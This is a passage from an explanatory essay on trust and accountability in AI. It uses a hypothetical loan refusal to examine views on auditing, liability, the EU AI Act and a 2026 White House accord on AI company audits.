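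Accountability is therefore an incomplete alternative to trustworthiness, because an accountability scheme has to get its standards from somewhere. The EU guidelines at least contain requirements on fairness and privacy. Lechterman also shares Floridi's complaint about a supermarket of principles. But we can judge Amina's original complaint without a theory of justice, because everyone agrees that a bank shouldn't refuse her over a stranger's debts. Lechterman thinks accountability is most useful against plain wrongs like this one. Where people still disagree, requiring companies to account for what they do can help reveal problems and refine the standards.

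### Trusting the people who check

Amina can't inspect the program, and she may not know that there was one. Most research on trust in AI is about a user who assesses a system, accepts the risk and then uses it. Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that this doesn't describe the public, who are mostly subject to AI rather than users of it. People often don't notice when AI is involved, lack the expertise to judge it and can't opt out. Their distrust doesn't push companies to improve either, because they can't switch to another provider.

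Knowles and Richards conclude that the public needs expert auditors to examine AI systems and someone with the authority to enforce verdicts against harmful ones, but doesn't need to trust individual systems. People already depend on similar arrangements. A patient in an unfamiliar hospital assumes that someone in a white coat is a doctor, without checking their training. The coat works as a sign only if it has a settled meaning and institutions punish people who break the rules.

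Knowles and Richards want AI developers to write documentation that outside auditors can use. They also want something like case law, a collection of decisions about particular systems, so that auditors can compare new systems with earlier ones. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Knowles warns that documentation meant to win over the public directly could become one more set of terms and conditions that nobody reads.

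Knowles and Richards go further and argue that explaining a system's inner workings to the public can reduce trust, because it implies that people have to judge the system for themselves. This argument doesn't fully hold in Amina's case. She doesn't need to know how the program combines its inputs, but she does need to know that it used a record of unpaid debts, because she can prove that the record isn't hers. Knowles and Richards want people to be able to challenge AI in court, and Amina could hardly do that without knowing the program had used this record.

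Knowles and Richards don't test their theory that the public distrusts AI because regulation is weak. Everett and colleagues suggest that people in some countries trust AI because they expect their government to regulate it well, which fits the theory but doesn't confirm it. Knowles and Richards also want regulators and companies to show the public that the regulatory system works, for instance by announcing when they have withdrawn a harmful product. Such displays can mislead if there is little real oversight. They accept that certificates help only if they come from a genuine audit.

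### Friends and services

In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which depends on someone's character and intentions, from social trust, which depends on laws and security technology that make strangers behave predictably. Someone sending a parcel across town can ask a friend or pay the post office, but only the post office could deliver parcels for millions of people who have never met.

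Lending has changed in the same way. People used to need a relationship with a banker, and now algorithms make the decision. Schneier thinks this gives borrowers more options, but admits that social trust also builds in prejudice and ignores context, because it relies on rules. A banker who had known Amina for years would probably have spotted the mistake at once.

Schneier's "category error" differs from the one Ryan alleges. Schneier means treating a service as a friend. People already do this with brands, and companies encourage it because they profit from it. A chatbot that talks like a person makes this mistake easier to make, and its owner can use the chatbot to steer people towards whoever has paid. Schneier therefore wants laws that bind the people and companies who control AI.

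Bryson says that citizens shouldn't trust corporations and Schneier says that they have to, but they disagree mostly about what "trust" means. Schneier describes social trust as "no more than reliability and predictability", which Annette Baier would call reliance. He accepts the phrase "trustworthy AI" only if the companies controlling the AI are trustworthy too. He proposes, among other things, giving these companies fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act in their users' interests, like those of doctors and lawyers. A company that kept such a duty would be trustworthy on Katherine Hawley's account, whatever its motives.

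According to Schneier, these laws need a way of detecting violations, and penalties large enough to change behaviour. A simple calculation shows why both are necessary. Suppose it would cost Amina's bank €2 million a year to check its records properly, and the fine for not checking is €10 million. A bank that cares only about money will check if

chance of detection × fine > cost of checking

This requires a chance of detection above 20% a year. If the regulator catches only one such bank in ten, the fine must exceed €20 million.

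### Ethics-based auditing

Floridi treats accountability as compatible with trustworthiness. In 2021 he and Jakob Mökander published a paper on ethics-based auditing as a way to develop trustworthy AI. Such an audit assesses whether the past or present behaviour of an organisation or system is consistent with relevant principles or norms. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) lists their work among the many frameworks and tools that the EU guidelines inspired.

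Auditors can examine a system's code, the reasoning behind its decisions or its effects on people. Reading the code would probably not help Amina, because the program worked as its designers intended but used a false record. Auditors who studied its effects might find the fault if they checked the records of a sample of refused applicants. Mökander and Floridi want audits to be continuous and constructive, so that an organisation learns from them while the system is in use. They also want auditors to consider the wider system around the software, and they want governments to give companies incentives to behave well.

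This is only partial accountability. The auditor has to take the principles from elsewhere and cannot punish anyone for the faults an audit finds. If the bank ignores the report, Amina still needs a regulator or a court.

### Before the harm, or after it?

By the time Amina wins her case, she may have lost the work she needed the van for. One answer, from Bryson's slides, is that law is more about dissuasion than making up for harm. A bank that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to look for them before anyone complains. Lechterman also mentions tools that work earlier, such as impact assessments, in which a developer predicts a system's harms and proposes ways to limit them.

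Deterrence is weaker when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might do. A firm worth €50 million can't lose more than €50 million, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a €5 billion disaster than a €50 million one. For harms on that scale, governments have to demand evidence of safety in advance, as they do for aircraft.

Accountability also depends on evidence. Bryson is optimistic about this because developers can log every step in building a system and everything it perceives and decides. In 2018, Bryson wrote that such logs had shown exactly what happened in every death involving a driverless car. But a log of what an opaque system did may not show why it did it, and Lechterman points out that experts can struggle to understand even readable code. When Reddit published code showing how its content moderation algorithm worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on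 how to interpret it.

Bryson replies that auditors should examine how people built, trained, tested and monitored the system, rather than the fine details of how it works. That would be enough for Amina's original complaint, because the bank's log would show which record the program used, and the credit agency's log would show when somebody merged the two files.

It would be harder to prove that the program discriminates against newcomers. Knowles and Richards note that laws against discrimination already apply to AI but are hard to enforce. A program can discriminate through data that seem to have nothing to do with a person's background, and its victims may never suspect it. Amina sees only her own refusal, and she would need the bank's data to find out that similar applicants got their loans. A system that waits for complaints will therefore miss many of these cases.

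### Who audits the auditors?

If an auditor examines the data for her, Amina depends on the auditor. An auditor whom the bank chooses and pays has a reason to go easy on it. Auditors can also depend on the company they review in other ways. For example, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of Anthropic's risk report. A regulator could appoint the auditors instead, but then Amina would depend on the regulator.

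Accountability therefore moves the need for trust to other people, whereas Bryson hopes it will remove that need. This is still an improvement if those people can check each other. Knowles and Richards argue that trust in institutions is stronger when it rests on checks and balances instead of the goodwill of powerful individuals. For example, courts can overrule a regulator and journalists can expose an auditor, so Amina doesn't have to trust any one of them completely.

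In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Onora O'Neill criticised Britain's culture of auditing. She argued that it made doctors, teachers and other professionals accountable in the wrong way, through targets and indicators that officials had chosen because they were easy to measure. Professionals then worked towards the indicators, and the paperwork took time away from patients and pupils. If a regulator scored Amina's bank on how quickly it closed complaints, the bank could improve its score by rejecting them faster. O'Neill's remedy was "intelligent accountability", which relies more on good governance and on the judgement of independent, well-informed people. Ethics-based auditing could provide that kind of accountability or repeat the problems she described, depending on whether the auditors investigate or only fill in a form.

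Greater openness doesn't always increase trust. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, cite O'Neill's example of yearly reports to the UK Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories. The reports were supposed to make research more trustworthy, but they seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. Trust can fall for good reasons, so this needn't count as a failure. But if a government wants trust mainly so that people will use AI, accountability may work against that aim.

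### How the AI Act uses the word "trustworthy"

One of the stated purposes of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The Act doesn't define "trustworthy". It instead sorts uses of AI by risk, and it sets penalties for breaking its rules. Most of the examples in the table come from *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025).

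| Risk | Examples | Main rule | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, harmful manipulation | Ban | February 2025 |
| High | Credit scoring, law enforcement | Risk management, good data, records, human oversight, accuracy | December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring |
| Limited | Chatbots, AI-generated content | Companies must tell people that they are dealing with AI | Mostly August 2026 |
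| Minimal | Spam filters | No specific duties | None |

Separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them, so in December 2026 Amina's bank doesn't yet have to meet them.

Once they apply, Amina will be able to ask the bank to explain the program's role in its decision. Companies that breach the high-risk duties will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act classifies AI systems, but its duties and fines fall on the organisations that supply or use them, which partly answers Schneier's complaint that the EU was trying to regulate the systems instead of the people behind them.

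According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, the expert group's guidelines form the "backbone" of the Act's approach to trustworthiness. Part of the benchmark that Floridi defended in 2019 has therefore become law. The rest is still optional, though the Act encourages suppliers of high-risk systems to adopt further requirements from the guidelines.

High-risk systems must carry the CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU rules also found on toys and kettles. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* interprets the mark as a shortcut that lets people rely on a system without investigating it, because regulators oversee the certification. This is close to what Knowles and Richards want. However, a company that makes a credit-scoring program assesses the program's conformity itself, and no outside body has to check, so the mark guarantees less than a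 customer might suppose.

### Acceptable to whom?

Laux and colleagues object that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They focus mainly on public services, where people often can't refuse to deal with AI. In 2020 the Commission had called lack of trust a main factor holding back AI and promised an "ecosystem of trust". Its proposal tried to create one by banning AI with unacceptable risks and requiring the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be acceptable. The adopted Act keeps that requirement.

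Suppose a bank's program wrongly refuses 2% of 50,000 applicants, or 1,000 people. The developer might find this acceptable if human loan officers used to refuse 3% wrongly. The 1,000 people might disagree, especially if most of them came from the same few streets. Technical expertise can establish the error rate but can't settle whether it is acceptable. Laux and colleagues complain that the EU's proposed AI Act left this judgement mostly to developers and gave no defined role to the people AI makes decisions about. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) adds that such judgements are partly political, and won't make AI more trustworthy unless the people who make them have legitimacy. It isn't obvious that a company that profits from selling the program has that legitimacy.

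Laux and colleagues also think it is futile to label a complex system "trustworthy" before it goes on sale, because trustworthiness has to be maintained through continuing controls, communication and accountability. They see the policy as circular, too. Studies have found that trust in institutions and acceptance of risk are correlated, but it is unclear which causes the other. If trust leads to acceptance, people will have to trust the Act before they accept AI's risks, yet the Act is supposed to create that trust.

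These are good reasons not to read "complies with the AI Act" as "deserves trust". They count less against the law itself, since a regulator has to decide whether a product can be sold and needs a threshold for doing so. The adopted Act also requires suppliers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after sale, and lets people complain to a public authority. Legislators could delete the word "trustworthy" from the Act and keep all of these duties.

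### Compensation

Amina already has some rights under the General Data Protection Regulation. She can have the false record corrected. If software alone made a decision that seriously affects her, she can usually ask for a person to review it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. She can also claim compensation, but she has to prove that a breach of the Regulation caused her loss.

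Bryson used the title of a November 2020 blog post to urge people not to buy AI if governments won't enforce liability. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make liability claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. This would have addressed the difficulty of getting evidence from opaque systems, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

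The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, does cover software. It also lets courts presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes the defect too difficult to prove. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would help a pedestrian hit by a driverless car but not Amina.

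### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

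The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

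The accord leaves much of what Lechterman counts as accountability unsettled. The companies have agreed to answer for their safety controls, but a committee of each company's own board reviews its compliance. The standards are internal, and the companies don't need to have them until a month after they hire the auditors who might check them. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Because the pledges are voluntary, a company that breaks one faces embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no penalty under the accord.

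Hiring outside auditors is still a step beyond self-assessment, which is all the EU requires of a company that makes a credit-scoring program. It will matter more if the auditors can publish their findings without being fired for it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. That could supply the missing sanction, but if each company still wrote its own standards, a company with weak ones could pass its audit.
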